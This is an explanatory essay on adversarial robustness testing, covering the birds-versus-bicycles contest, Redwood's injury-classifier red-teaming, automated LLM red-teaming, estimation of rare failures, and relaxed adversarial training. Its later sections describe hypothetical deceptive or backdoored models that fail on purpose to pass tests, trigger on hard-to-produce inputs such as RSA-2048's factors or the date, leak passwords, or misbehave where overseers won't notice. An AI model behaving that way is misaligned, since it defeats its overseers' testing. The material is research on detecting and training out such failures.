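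The first defence to last 90 days wins half of the prize money, and the other half is for attackers. A defence could last that long because nobody tried to attack it, so the 90 days start only once the defence is "staked", meaning that the organisers or its designers have offered a prize for breaking it.

### Who decides what is a bird?

A picture made from scratch has no label, unlike a slightly altered photograph, so people have to judge it. A picture counts only if at least three judges all answer "definitely yes" for one class and "definitely no" for the other. The bird or bicycle must fill at least half of the picture, with nothing cut off or hidden. Photorealistic renderings are allowed, but toys and paintings aren't. These rules stop attackers from winning with pictures on which the classifier's answer is defensible.

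An attacker can still search for pictures that fool the judges. Suppose each judge is wrongly certain about an unclear picture 10% of the time, independently of the others. All three will then be wrong about 1 unclear picture in 1,000. The rules let a team submit ten pictures a day, so a team that submitted 900 unclear pictures over 90 days would have about a 59% chance of getting at least one through. The real risk could be higher, because a picture that misleads one person will often mislead another.

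Defenders can therefore appeal to a review board, which may ask more judges or decide the case itself. The organisers also planned to publish each judge's answers and recheck every rejected picture before awarding the main prize. This seems a reasonable safeguard, though it leaves the hardest cases to a few people.

Even pictures of birds and bicycles caused disputes. Ecosyste.ms' *openphilanthropy/unrestricted-adversarial-examples issues and pull requests*, an index of the project's discussions, lists users' questions about which pictures are unambiguous, what "occluded" means and whether some training labels are wrong.

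Researchers who publish unrestricted attacks have rarely tested them carefully on people. *How Real Is Real?* (2024) reports that few publications used human evaluation and that none had statistically significant results. *SCOOTER* (2025), a later study with over 30,000 human ratings, found that people could easily tell authentic pictures from attacked ones. That contradicts claims that the changes are imperceptible, but it wouldn't disqualify the pictures from the contest, where an obviously edited picture is a valid attack if everyone agrees that it shows a bird.

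### The warm-up

Before offering prizes, the organisers wanted to see classifiers beat three fixed attacks:

- The spatial attack tries a grid of rotations and shifts.
- SPSA makes small changes to many pixels. It estimates which changes will help by observing how the classifier's probabilities respond.
- The boundary attack sees only the classifier's labels, and moves along the border between "bird" and "bicycle" in search of a wrongly labelled picture close to the original.

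They later added common corruptions, which degrade a picture without searching for a failure. Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* preserves the scoreboard, which gives accuracy at 80% coverage:

| Classifier | Date | Clean | Corruptions | Spatial | SPSA | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet trained on ImageNet, undefended | Sept 2018 | 100% | 99.2% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
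| ResNet trained on birds and bicycles, undefended | Oct 2018 | 98.8% | 74.6% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| TRADESv2 | Jan 2019 | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| LLR_ADV_TRAIN | Dec 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

ResNet is a standard design for image classifiers. Guessing between two classes would give 50% accuracy, so 1.6% means the attack reversed nearly every answer. The same classifier got 99.2% on corrupted pictures, so a test on natural shift can reveal very little about accuracy under adversarial shift.

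The boundary attack used only 100 pictures, so TRADESv2's 95% means it made four or five mistakes. That looks almost perfect, but the contest would have allowed none.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), which introduced the TRADES method, shows pictures of birds and bicycles altered by the boundary attack against a classifier trained with TRADES. The altered pictures of each had obvious features of the other. If that is typical, attacks on better classifiers may increasingly produce pictures that the judges would reject as unclear.

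A perfect score in the warm-up is weak evidence of robustness. Brown and colleagues showed this with a deliberately uninteresting defence that stopped both SPSA and the boundary attack without improving the underlying classifier. It added random noise to each picture, which disrupted the boundary attack, and reported every probability as exactly 0 or 1, which blocked SPSA by gradient masking.

The December 2019 entry, by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato, was a more serious attempt. It combined training on attacked pictures with a method from Qin, Martens and colleagues' *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, which encourages a classifier to behave almost linearly around each training picture. But the paper warns that training against weak attacks produces models that fail against stronger ones. If the organisers could verify the entry's score of 100%, it met their condition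 for starting the contest. It was still unknown whether the classifier would survive a week of attackers who could send any picture.

### Did the contest ever run?

In April 2020, the organisers wrote that they were verifying this entry with their advisory board and preparing to launch the full contest. A July 2024 copy on Ecosyste.ms still showed the same notice and described the contest as a future event. The project was last changed in September 2020, according to Good First Issue's listing *openphilanthropy/unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, which was updated in December 2025.

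Users later opened discussions titled "Has this contest been abandoned ?" and "What's the current status of the project?" These records contain no list of staked defences, no successful attack and no winner. The contest probably never started, although the records include no official cancellation or reason for one.

So nobody knows whether a classifier could have lasted 90 days. The warm-up confirmed that undefended classifiers fail badly against simple attacks, and that designers can defend against attacks they know about in advance. The more ambitious goal of making no confident mistakes on any clear picture remained untested.

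### Abstaining on everything unusual

In an online discussion of the contest, one reader asked whether the rules encouraged a defence to abstain on everything outside the private set. Another replied that someone might learn the contents of that set by submitting many defences, but that the organisers reserved the right to run further tests and could reject such an entry. The same reader added that abstaining because the defence had detected signs of an attack would be a perfectly fair solution.

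The reply seems right about safety. A defence can't check an image against the private pictures, so it has to recognise ordinary birds and bicycles in general and reject everything else, which is novelty detection. An attacker who can see the detector can search for a strange picture that it accepts. Building a detector that withstood such attacks for 90 days would be a remarkable achievement.

But the objection is right about a weakness in how the contest measures usefulness. The rules give the same credit for abstaining on an attacker's picture as for labelling it correctly, and they measure coverage only on ordinary pictures. A winning defence could therefore abstain on every bird seen from below and every bicycle in the snow, as well as on one in five ordinary pictures. Taylor and colleagues wanted a system that queries its user only when necessary, but this one might query constantly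 outside the conditions of the private set. A second coverage requirement, for clear but unusual pictures that nobody had chosen as attacks, would remove much of the problem.

### What would a real attacker do?

The decision to allow any picture reflects a broader argument about threat models. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for real systems whose attackers would have to obey the rules that researchers usually assume. They sorted attackers by what they may submit:

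| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes that no person can detect | No compelling example found |
| A given input with any changes that preserve its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped to evade a copyright filter |
| Any input that doesn't look suspicious | A disguise that gets a banned person past cameras and guards |
| Any input with the required content | Spam that still advertises, or malware that still works |
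| Anything | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

Many researchers had justified studying tiny changes with the example of an attacker who slightly alters a stop sign to confuse a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking the sign over is easier. It takes no knowledge of machine learning, works in any light, and already happens by accident. Viewers of a pirated boxing match will also put up with obvious cropping, because they want the attacker to succeed.

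The contest belongs in the fourth row. An attacker's picture must clearly show a bird or a bicycle, but it doesn't have to resemble any particular photograph. This rule seems much closer to what a spammer can do than a limit on how far each pixel may change.

Tests with small changes are still useful, because the contest's attackers could make such changes too, and a classifier that gave confident wrong answers under them would lose. But passing such a test is far from enough to win.

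Gilmer and colleagues also consider whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If the attacker has to commit to a procedure that doesn't depend on the defender's model, the defender can collect examples and train on them. In the contest, the defender moves first, so attackers can adapt their attacks to the classifier. The warm-up was easier for defenders because they knew the attack methods before they built their classifiers, even though the methods adjusted each picture to the classifier.

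### Attacks the defender hasn't seen

An easier way to imitate an inventive attacker is to withhold some types of attack until the test. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, withheld six. One changes pixels under a limit on the total change, one warps the picture, and one alters its JPEG encoding. The other three add fog, snow or a striped texture called Gabor noise, and adjust the pattern to cause mistakes. Light snowflakes placed by the attack did more damage than heavy random snow.

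For each type of attack A, they tested a model at six strengths and calculated

score(A) = 100 × (sum of the model's accuracies) / (sum of the best accuracies from training against A).

A model scores 50 if its six accuracies add up to 2 and those of specially trained models add up to 4. The final result is the average score over the six withheld types.

After ordinary training, a model scored 14.0 on the withheld types of attack. Training against attacks that could change each colour value by up to 4 (out of 255) raised this to 42.3, so training against one kind of attack helped considerably against others. Raising the limit to 16 improved the score against that same kind of attack from 72.1 to 89.1, but the score on the withheld types fell to 37.5. A designer who tested only against the attack used in training would have thought the model trained with the higher limit was much better. The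 best model trained against another standard attack, which limits the overall change to a picture, scored 50.7 on the withheld types. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures was 76.8%, compared with 86.7% after ordinary training.

In a revised version of the paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues argue that developers are unlikely to have access to every attack their systems will face. Withholding attacks addresses this better than the warm-up did, but only until the attacks are published. The code for the six types is now public, so Kang and colleagues had to ask designers not to train on them. The average can also hide a complete failure on one type, and the models could not abstain. The contest's design avoids these problems because attackers can keep inventing new methods and a single confident mistake breaks a defence.

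### Only clear cases count

Brown and Olsson wanted to make the contest as easy as possible for defenders, so they planned to discard pictures that people find ambiguous, such as a bird riding a bicycle, and pictures in which neither object is obvious, such as an aerial view of a park. That was sensible for a first contest, since nobody knew whether a defence could handle even the clear cases.

A picture that is clear to people can still be ambiguous given the training data. Suppose every bird in the training pictures is in the sky and every bicycle is on a road. The judges would all recognise a pigeon standing on a road, but a classifier could fit the training pictures by learning either "bird" or "thing in the sky", and only the first would include the pigeon. A classifier that confidently called it a bicycle would lose, so the contest covers some failures to notice inductive ambiguity.

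The contest leaves out cases in which only the operators can say what they meant. "Bicycle" and "anything with pedals" may both fit the training pictures, but they give different answers for a tricycle, so the classifier should ask the operators about it. Under the contest's rules, a tricycle is not clearly a bicycle or a bird, so the judges would throw the picture out whatever the classifier answered. A defence could therefore win the main prize while confidently labelling every tricycle a bicycle.

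## How do people and models search for failures, and what does finding none prove?

The contest with birds and bicycles probably never attracted any attackers, but Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, hired people to attack its own text classifier. Ziegler and colleagues wanted a system that could continue stories without ever having a character injured. They measured how long people took to find a failure, and these times showed differences between classifiers that tests on ordinary stories could not.

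### Stories in which nobody gets hurt

A language model reads a three-sentence excerpt from fan fiction and writes a possible next sentence. A classifier then scores how likely the sentence is to introduce an injury, which includes illness, death and anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. If the score is above a threshold, the system discards the sentence and tries again, up to 100 times. The classifier fails if it lets through a sentence that introduces an injury.

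Ziegler and colleagues first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled examples. If a labeller answered "Unsure", they treated the sentence as injurious, to make the classifier cautious. They then attacked the classifier in three ways and retrained it on the results:

- Contractors wrote examples by hand while watching the classifier's score. They could submit an example if it contained an injury but scored below 5%.
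- GPT-3, a language model, paraphrased the examples that had worked.
- Contractors rewrote examples with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

For the final tests, Ziegler and colleagues lowered the threshold as far as they could without human judges finding the stories noticeably worse. The system then rejected any sentence that scored above about 0.2%. This included about a quarter of harmless sentences, so coverage was only about 75%. The low coverage hardly mattered because the language model could always generate another sentence, whereas a tank classifier can't replace its input.

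The original classifier and the one trained on all three kinds of attack each missed 2 of the 2,447 injuries in a test set of about 100,000 ordinary examples. Judged only by these results, the extra training would seem to have made no difference.

### Minutes per failure

The time that contractors needed to find a failure did change. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
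|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 minutes (16–24) | 13 minutes (12–14) |
| After training on attacks | 44 minutes (31–67) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

In the abstract of the conference version, Ziegler and colleagues claim that training tripled the time taken to find a failure without the tool, but these figures give a factor of 2.2.

The time needed to find a failure is a useful worst-case measure because a search can produce many failures even when random tests produce almost none. It also gives a rough idea of how much effort an attack would take. But these times are averages, calculated by dividing the total time by the number of failures. A contractor who discovers a trick and reuses it finds later failures faster, so the first failure may take longer than the average.

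Doubling the average time needed to find a failure gives less protection than it may seem to. If failures turn up at a constant rate, once every T minutes on average, the chance of finding at least one within t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/T). At that rate, an hour's search with the tool would have a 99% chance of finding a failure in the original classifier and a 90% chance in the retrained one.

The result also depends on the searchers and their tools. Contractors with the tool took 26 minutes to make the retrained classifier fail, not much longer than contractors without it took with the original, so the better tool cancelled out most of the benefit of training. Members of the research team, who used different strategies from the contractors, found failures involving more serious injuries. A time to failure therefore means little unless the evaluator also describes who searched, with what tools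 and for what kind of failure.

Many of the contractors' examples were borderline. Labellers disagreed about 0.4% of ordinary examples but about 10% of adversarial ones. In a small sample, the original classifier's worst failure involved a character who had lost his only hand, while the retrained classifier's worst failure only implied that someone's father had died. The contest with birds and bicycles would have excluded many such cases. Borderline cases are useful for testing ambiguity detection, but an evaluator should count them separately from obvious injuries that the classifier missed.

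### What Redwood concluded later

Redwood Research wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022) that its original announcement had been too positive. Training on attacks had not reduced the failure rate on random examples, and the classifier still missed obvious injuries. In about 40 minutes, one researcher used the tool to write a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier scored it 0.10%, low enough to pass.

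The team suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier recognising the style of the attacks. It may have learned to treat signs of the rewriting tool as suspicious without getting better at recognising injuries. If so, the increase from 13 to 26 minutes partly measures how long contractors needed to get around a detector for their own earlier work, and the improvement might barely slow an attacker with a different style.

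Redwood Research also thought it had made avoidable mistakes. It asked contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible, which encouraged borderline examples, instead of rewarding them for severe injuries. Many contractors kept repeating simple tactics. More frequent retraining would have forced them to find new ones, but the team retrained the classifier only once while they were using the final tool. The classifier was also small and failed to learn much from the attacks. When the strict threshold was replaced with one of 50%, it labelled over 99% of the tool-assisted examples in a held-out set as harmless, although most were injurious.

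The team therefore concluded that robustness isn't easy to achieve, and that the project gave little evidence about how well a better-executed attempt could do on an easier task. That seems fair. In Christiano's terms, the misses were benign failures, because the classifier didn't understand some injuries. A larger model would probably have missed fewer, but that wouldn't have shown whether the method could prevent malign failures.

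### Models that search

Paying people to write attacks is expensive, so Ziegler and colleagues also tried to train a language model to do it. They had no automatic way to tell whether a sentence was injurious, so they rewarded the model for sentences on which two classifiers, trained on somewhat different data, strongly disagreed. This is close to a search for inductive ambiguity. The model often found harmless sentences that one classifier wrongly rejected, and it tended to repeat itself. Disagreements over harmless sentences and over injurious ones would both help test whether a system asks when it should, so the idea may suit ambiguity detection better than it suited this project.

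The search for failures is easier to automate when a program can judge the results. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used one language model to write questions for a chatbot and a classifier to check the replies for offensive content. This method found tens of thousands of offensive replies. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) instead collected 38,961 attacks written by people. In that study, models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger, but the other types tested did not.

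An automated search can also exploit errors in the judge. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), the automated search found replies that the judge rated more than 50% likely to be toxic, while no human participant did. But one of those replies, rated 98.7% likely to be toxic, explained that cats cannot be friends with humans because cats are not sentient. This is wrong about cats but probably not toxic. A search that maximises a judge's score will tend to find replies that the judge misrates, so people need to check at least a sample of what it finds.

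Search methods differ in which failures they find, how varied those failures are and how much work they require. Random sampling finds failures in proportion to how often ordinary use would produce them, but a failure that occurs once in a million uses takes an average of a million tests to find. People can recognise failures that no program can judge, but the injury study needed at least 13 minutes of paid work per failure. A language model can write far more tests than people can. If it learns from its successes, it can find rarer failures but may keep finding the same one. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes one attempt to generate tests that are both varied and successful.

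A weaker model can be the better choice for finding failures if it is cheap enough to make many more attempts on the same budget. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) compared an expensive model with a cheap one that could write 10 to 100 times as many queries for the same money. In one example, the expensive model found more dangerous queries when both made the same number of attempts, but the cheap model did better with ten times as many. They also used small trials to predict which model would find the more dangerous query. The prediction was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that won more often. It was right 79% of the time when the results differed by a factor of more than 100.

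By 2026, AI research agents such as those in *Claudini* were also searching for failures. They may soon find failures faster than human contractors do, in which case any time to failure measured with contractors would be an overestimate. Testers can check how good a searcher is by planting failures for it to find, but they also need to know what to conclude when it finds nothing.

### A million clean tests

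*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, by alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, considers how likely a system is to fail at least once in its next m uses after passing n tests without a failure. Hubinger calls this case "random unacceptability". He assumes that the system behaves acceptably with the same unknown probability p at every step, independently of the other steps. He starts from a uniform prior, which treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely before the tests.

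The chance of passing n tests is pⁿ. After n passes, the probability density of p is therefore (n + 1)pⁿ, where the factor n + 1 makes the total probability 1. The chance of m more steps without a failure is

∫₀¹ (n + 1) pⁿ · pᵐ dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1),

so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) = m/(n + m + 1).

After a million clean tests, the chance of a failure in the next million uses is about 50%, and after a billion it is about 0.1%. Getting the chance of failure down to 0.1% takes about a thousand times as many clean tests as the system will have uses. A chatbot that answers a billion queries a day would need about a trillion clean tests to reach 0.1% for its first day.

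The chance of catastrophe is much lower if one failure is tolerable and only a second would be catastrophic. After n clean tests, the chance of at least k failures in m uses is roughly (m/(n + m))ᵏ when n and m are large. With ten clean tests for every use, the chance of at least one failure is about 9%, and the chance of at least two is about 0.8%.

The prior also matters a lot. Suppose someone thought before testing that the system had a 50% chance of being unable to fail, and otherwise held the same prior as above. After a million clean tests, they would put the chance of a failure in the next million uses at about 1 in 2 million, instead of 1 in 2. Such confidence seems hard to justify for a large neural network, given how often attackers find failures in systems that pass ordinary tests.

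Hubinger also considers a deceptive model that deliberately fails at random, so as to maximise its chance of passing all n tests and then failing at least once in the next m steps. If p is its chance of not failing at each step, that combined chance is pⁿ(1 − pᵐ), which is largest when pᵐ = n/(n + m). A model that passes the tests then has an m/(n + m) chance of failing later, almost the same as before. The formula therefore still roughly holds for this kind of deception, provided the steps are independent and alike.

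An attacker who chooses the inputs breaks that assumption. A system that fails on one ordinary input in a billion has about a 0.1% chance of failing in a million random uses. But an attacker who knows a failing input can make it fail on the first try, and so can anyone he tells. The assumption also breaks if the system can detect that testing has ended, for example from the date or from something that testers cannot produce.

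A search that finds no failures is more relevant to an attack than a random test that finds none. A similar calculation applies, with hours in place of steps. Suppose a red team searches for 1,000 hours and finds nothing, and every rate of finding failures seemed equally likely beforehand. Equally skilled attackers who then search for a total of 1,000 hours have a 50% chance of finding a failure. If a better tool makes them twice as fast, their chance rises to 67%. A public system may face many more hours of attack than its developer can pay for in testing.

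### Estimating failures too rare to see

Random tests would need billions of inputs to measure a failure rate of one in a billion. Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to do it with far fewer in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They estimated how often random inputs would make small language models, with one, two or four layers, choose a particular next token (a word or part of a word). They calculated the true rates from about 4.3 billion inputs and selected tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so random testing would almost always find nothing.

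Importance sampling draws inputs from a new distribution that makes the target token more common, and corrects for the change. If an input x has probability p(x) in the original distribution and q(x) in the new one, it counts as p(x)/q(x) when it produces the token. An input that the new distribution makes 10,000 times more likely counts as 1/10,000. The estimate is right on average, but the method has to find inputs that trigger the token, which makes it a form of red-teaming.

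The alternative, activation extrapolation, needs no such input. It records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs and estimates how often activations of that kind would produce the token. One version splits each recorded activation into two parts, treats the parts as independent and considers every pairing of a first part with a second part, so 65,536 recordings give about 4.3 billion combinations.

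Importance sampling was more accurate in these tests, and both approaches beat plain random testing. But searching would be hopeless in Wu and Hilton's example of a cryptographic hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking string of digits. Finding an input that produces one particular string is practically impossible, yet by treating the output as random, a tester can easily estimate how often a random input will produce that string. A tester who fails to find a failure may therefore learn very little about how many there are.

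In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) used the same models and tokens and found that importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens, because none of the inputs it sampled produced them. The true rate was above zero for every one of these tokens. A tester who finds no failures might make the same mistake by concluding that the failure rate is zero.

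Wu and Hilton score estimates with the penalty r − ln r − 1, where r is the true rate divided by the estimate. The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. They therefore used the true rates, which a real tester wouldn't know, to adjust the estimates before scoring them. Parulekar and Liu proposed a score that stays finite at zero and lets the evaluator decide how much more to penalize an underestimate than an overestimate.

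They also proposed a method that splits a rare event into more common steps. If an activation must pass nine levels in turn, and has a one in ten chance of reaching each level once it has reached the one before, its chance of reaching the last is one in a billion. This method's estimates were the closest to the true rates on average but varied widely. Wu and Hilton's method of pairing activations tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, and did better when the score heavily penalised underestimates. A method that tends to overestimate seems preferable for a detector if a single miss could be catastrophic.

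Jones and colleagues worked with much larger models, from Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 families. A query that fails to get a harmful answer once may succeed if repeated often enough. They call a query's chance of success on each attempt its elicitation probability. They measured this probability for a small set of queries and used the ten highest values to predict the highest value in a much larger set.

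The method assumes that the logarithm of the highest failure probability shrinks in magnitude by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, if the most dangerous of 100 queries causes a failure with probability 10⁻⁶, and the most dangerous of 1,000 does so with probability 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third. If this continues, the most dangerous of 100,000 queries should cause a failure about 1.7% of the time.

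Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to make predictions about 90,000, and 86% of their predictions about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, 72% of predictions were that close, and the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same predictions as the 72%, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The method may therefore be useful for planning tests, but a low forecast is weak evidence that a system is safe.

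The forecasts also assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues studied attackers who do not adapt, and acknowledge that real attackers may. A forecast based on 900 clumsy attempts at misuse may not hold for an attacker who learns from each refusal. Wu and Hilton used even simpler inputs, drawing each token independently of the others.

Wu and Hilton suggest covering inputs that tests would miss by using a distribution that gives some probability to every input the system could meet. A proof that the failure rate on this distribution was lower than the probability of the least likely input would then rule out every failure, including those an attacker could find. But a model with a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, like theirs, has more than 10¹⁴⁰ possible inputs of 30 tokens. Even if all were equally likely, the proof would have to establish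 a failure rate below 1 in 10¹⁴⁰. The experiments so far go down to about 1 in 10⁹ and produce only estimates.

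## How can a system be trained against inputs that nobody can construct?

Red teams find failures by producing inputs that cause them, but they cannot produce some inputs before the system is in use. Christiano proposes letting the red team describe such an input instead. The version that researchers have run is simpler and alters a model's internal activations.

### Learning with catastrophes

In 2016, Christiano described a general model of learning in which some failures must not happen even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 mph in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. An agent goes through a series of episodes, each of which produces a transcript of what the agent observed and did, and a reward between 0 and 1. During training, the designers can show any transcript, real or invented, to an oracle, such as a human analyst, who decides whether it is catastrophic.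 In real episodes there is no time to consult the oracle, and a single catastrophic transcript makes the whole run a failure.

The oracle should call a transcript catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were ones it could fairly be expected to handle. With unlimited access to the oracle, the designers could make any competent learning algorithm safe by doing the following before each real episode:

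1. Run the agent in every possible environment and show the oracle each transcript.
2. If a transcript is catastrophic, add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and go back to step 1.
3. If none is, begin the real episode.

This process must end because each visit to step 2 corrects a mistake the agent would still have made, and a competent learner needs only a limited number of corrections. The number of visits is at most the time the algorithm needs to learn the best policy that avoids catastrophes, plus the number of episodes. Like KWIK learning, the method needs no assumption about which inputs are likely, because step 1 covers all of them.

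Step 1 also makes the method impractical. If the environment can send one of two observations at each of 100 time steps, there are about 10³⁰ possible sequences. Checking them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

Christiano also assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. A commenter objected that this is false if the oracle judges only outcomes, since some environments would produce the bad outcome regardless of the agent's actions. So the oracle has to judge the agent's decisions. If the agent is a classifier that may abstain, and a catastrophe is a confident mistake, the assumption is trivially true because it can abstain on every input. The reward then has to keep its coverage high.

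The same commenter wondered whether this training was necessary, since even a fairly weak agent that wanted to help its operators and accept their corrections would know to avoid catastrophes. Another replied that worst-case training might be needed to produce such an agent. The reply seems right to methodical designers, because they cannot assume that an agent already has the disposition they are trying to create.

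### An input that is easy to recognise and infeasible to produce

Adversarial training replaces the search over every environment with a second model, the adversary, which plays the environment in games with the agent. If the adversary causes a catastrophe, the agent trains on that transcript with a reward of −1, the adversary gets +1, and a new game starts. Once the agent has survived a set number of games in a row, the real episode begins. The hope is that if the adversary can't cause a catastrophe, the real environment won't either.

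Christiano explains why this may fail. Suppose finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds of searching. A year of testing then finds 24 failures. If users and attackers later search a million times as much, they will find about 20 more.

Some failures would escape even an adversary who understood the model perfectly. Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* discusses an example based on RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a factoring challenge. The number is the product of two primes, which nobody knew at the time. Suppose a model behaves well unless its input contains those primes. The model can check for them with one multiplication, but an adversary would have to factor the number to trigger the failure. The model could pass every test and then fail years later, after someone publishes the factors.

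The same problem arises with any condition that is easier to check than to produce. A model's trigger could also be a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproven conjecture in mathematics, in which case the adversary couldn't even be sure that such an input exists. A simpler trigger is the year. Testers can type a false date, but they may find it hard to make everything else in the input consistent with it.

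This is an extreme form of inductive ambiguity. "Behave well" and "behave well unless the factors appear" agree on every input that anyone can produce, so both fit any amount of training data. But a person can still say what the model should do if the factors appear, even without knowing them.

### Letting the adversary describe the input

In relaxed adversarial training, the adversary only has to supply a pseudo-input, which is a description of a class of inputs, such as "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then judges how the model would behave on inputs that fit the description.

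Hubinger quotes two conditions that Christiano sets for the descriptions, or pseudo-inputs. It must still be fairly easy for the model to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input, and it must be easy for the adversary to find one on which the model behaves unacceptably, if there is one. These conditions conflict, because a more permissive set of descriptions helps the adversary but may include some that no model could handle. As an example of a description to exclude, Hubinger gives "a distribution over inputs that would cause the agent to want to kill everyone", which assumes the failure the adversary is supposed to find.

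"Acceptable" is a low standard here, because it includes honest mistakes and doing nothing useful. To use the method against confident mistakes, designers would have to define acceptable behaviour as giving the right answer or abstaining. That standard is harder to meet and harder for an overseer to judge.

In Hubinger's formal version, the overseer is an amplified copy of the model, for example a person who can consult the model as often as they like. The adversary proposes a description α, and the model's penalty is

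P(α holds for an input in deployment) × P(the model behaves unacceptably, given that α holds).

The overseer estimates both probabilities. Far-fetched descriptions then matter little because they are unlikely to hold, so designers don't have to exclude each one by hand.

Suppose a model that answers email behaves well unless a message contains the factors of RSA-2048, in which case it usually sends out its user's passwords. The adversary can't factor the number, but it inspects the model and finds a part that multiplies numbers in the message and compares the result with RSA-2048. With invented probabilities, some descriptions it could propose are:

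| Description | Chance that a message fits | Chance of unacceptable behaviour if it does | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The message contains the factors | 1 in 1 million | 95% | 0.95 in 1 million |
| The message contains the factors and is in French | 1 in 20 million | 95% | 0.05 in 1 million |
| Any message | 100% | 0.95 in 1 million | 0.95 in 1 million |

Training can now reduce the penalty. The model has little control over whether the factors appear, so the way to do this is to lower the 95%. If training removes the part of the model that checks for the factors, the penalty falls to almost zero. Ordinary adversarial training couldn't have done this, because it would never have produced a transcript to learn from.

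The last row shows a weakness in the formula. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the chance that a message both fits the description and causes a failure. "Any message" therefore gets the highest possible penalty, although it gives no information about the fault. Hubinger wrote that the formula equals the true failure rate only when a description matches exactly the inputs that cause failures, but a commenter pointed out that this also holds for a description that matches every input.

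Hubinger accepts that the adversary could propose something as empty as "an input on which the model behaves unacceptably", which would leave all the work to the overseer. He still thinks an adversary helps, because designers can restrict it to descriptions that are easy to check and reward it during training for descriptions that the overseer finds convincing. But this mostly replaces the problem of finding an input with the problem of estimating a probability, which is especially hard when nobody can produce an example.

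### Can the overseer be trusted?

Since the overseer is built from the model, a bad model could produce a bad overseer. Hubinger calls this the recursion problem. He suggests keeping people involved, at least early on, and using an older version of the model that they already trust. Suppose a model would need at least 1,000 further training steps to learn to deceive this older version. The designers could stop after 999 steps and have the trusted version look for the point where unacceptable behaviour began. If such behaviour persists once it appears, they can find that point in about ten checks by halving the range each time. They would then retrain from just before it.

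The oversight problem is how even a trustworthy overseer could correct a bad model. Hubinger breaks it down into four conditions:

- If the overseer thinks the chance of unacceptable behaviour is below some limit, it really is below that limit.
- If a model's chance of unacceptable behaviour is above the limit, some description would convince the overseer of this.
- The adversary can find that description without too much difficulty.
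- There is a good model that training can find without too much difficulty and that the overseer can confidently approve.

An overseer who is suspicious by default makes the second and third conditions easier to meet, because the adversary only has to point to a plausible failure that the overseer can't rule out, rather than prove that a model is bad. But suspicion makes the last condition harder to meet, because a good model has to show that it is good. The overseer faces the same trade-off as a detector that abstains whenever it is unsure, and could end up approving nothing.

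Hubinger considers the last condition the most critical, and thinks the whole approach depends on transparency, the ability to understand a model by looking inside it. He suggests inspecting the trained model, rewarding it during training for being understandable, or designing its structure to be understandable from the start. In the email example, the adversary succeeded only because it could recognise a multiplication inside the model, and real models may be harder to read.

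### Objections and harder cases

A commenter on Hubinger's proposal worried that penalising a model for appearing unacceptable could produce one that merely appears acceptable. Hubinger replied that this was one of the main concerns, but that the overseer's judgments only need to work before the model becomes deceptive. The problem would then be ordinary overfitting, in which training exploits errors in the judgments without the model trying to fool anyone. He hoped to avoid deception by having the overseer enforce a simpler, easily verified property.

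The reply depends on catching the model early enough. Christiano also worries that, even without deception, repeated training against the failures people can understand may remove only those and leave the ones they can't. If his tools revealed a potential catastrophe and he had any doubts about the tools, he would treat it as a near miss and seriously rework the project instead of training the failure away. At the very least, designers should keep some of their tools out of training, for the same reason that they should withhold some types of attack until the test.

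Another commenter argued that the adversary has the harder job, since it must think of a dangerous situation in advance while the model only has to recognise it when it occurs. But if the model already stores a trigger, an adversary with good enough transparency tools can read it off. The objection is stronger for models that have not yet worked out when they would misbehave, because they may contain no trigger to find. Hubinger calls this suboptimality alignment, where a model behaves well only because of some gap in its knowledge or reasoning, and might stop if it had more information or more time to think.

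The same commenter noticed that the inputs a model receives in deployment depend partly on the model, so the probability in the formula changes as training changes the model. They suggested asking what would happen if the designers stopped training and deployed the model now, which seems to remove most of the difficulty.

Hubinger describes two further hard cases. First, a model may run its own learning process while in use, and what it learns may be untrustworthy even if the model itself is trustworthy. Second, a model may form its own idea of what the overseer considers unacceptable, then misbehave only where it expects the overseer not to notice. Access to the model's training history might help an overseer detect this.

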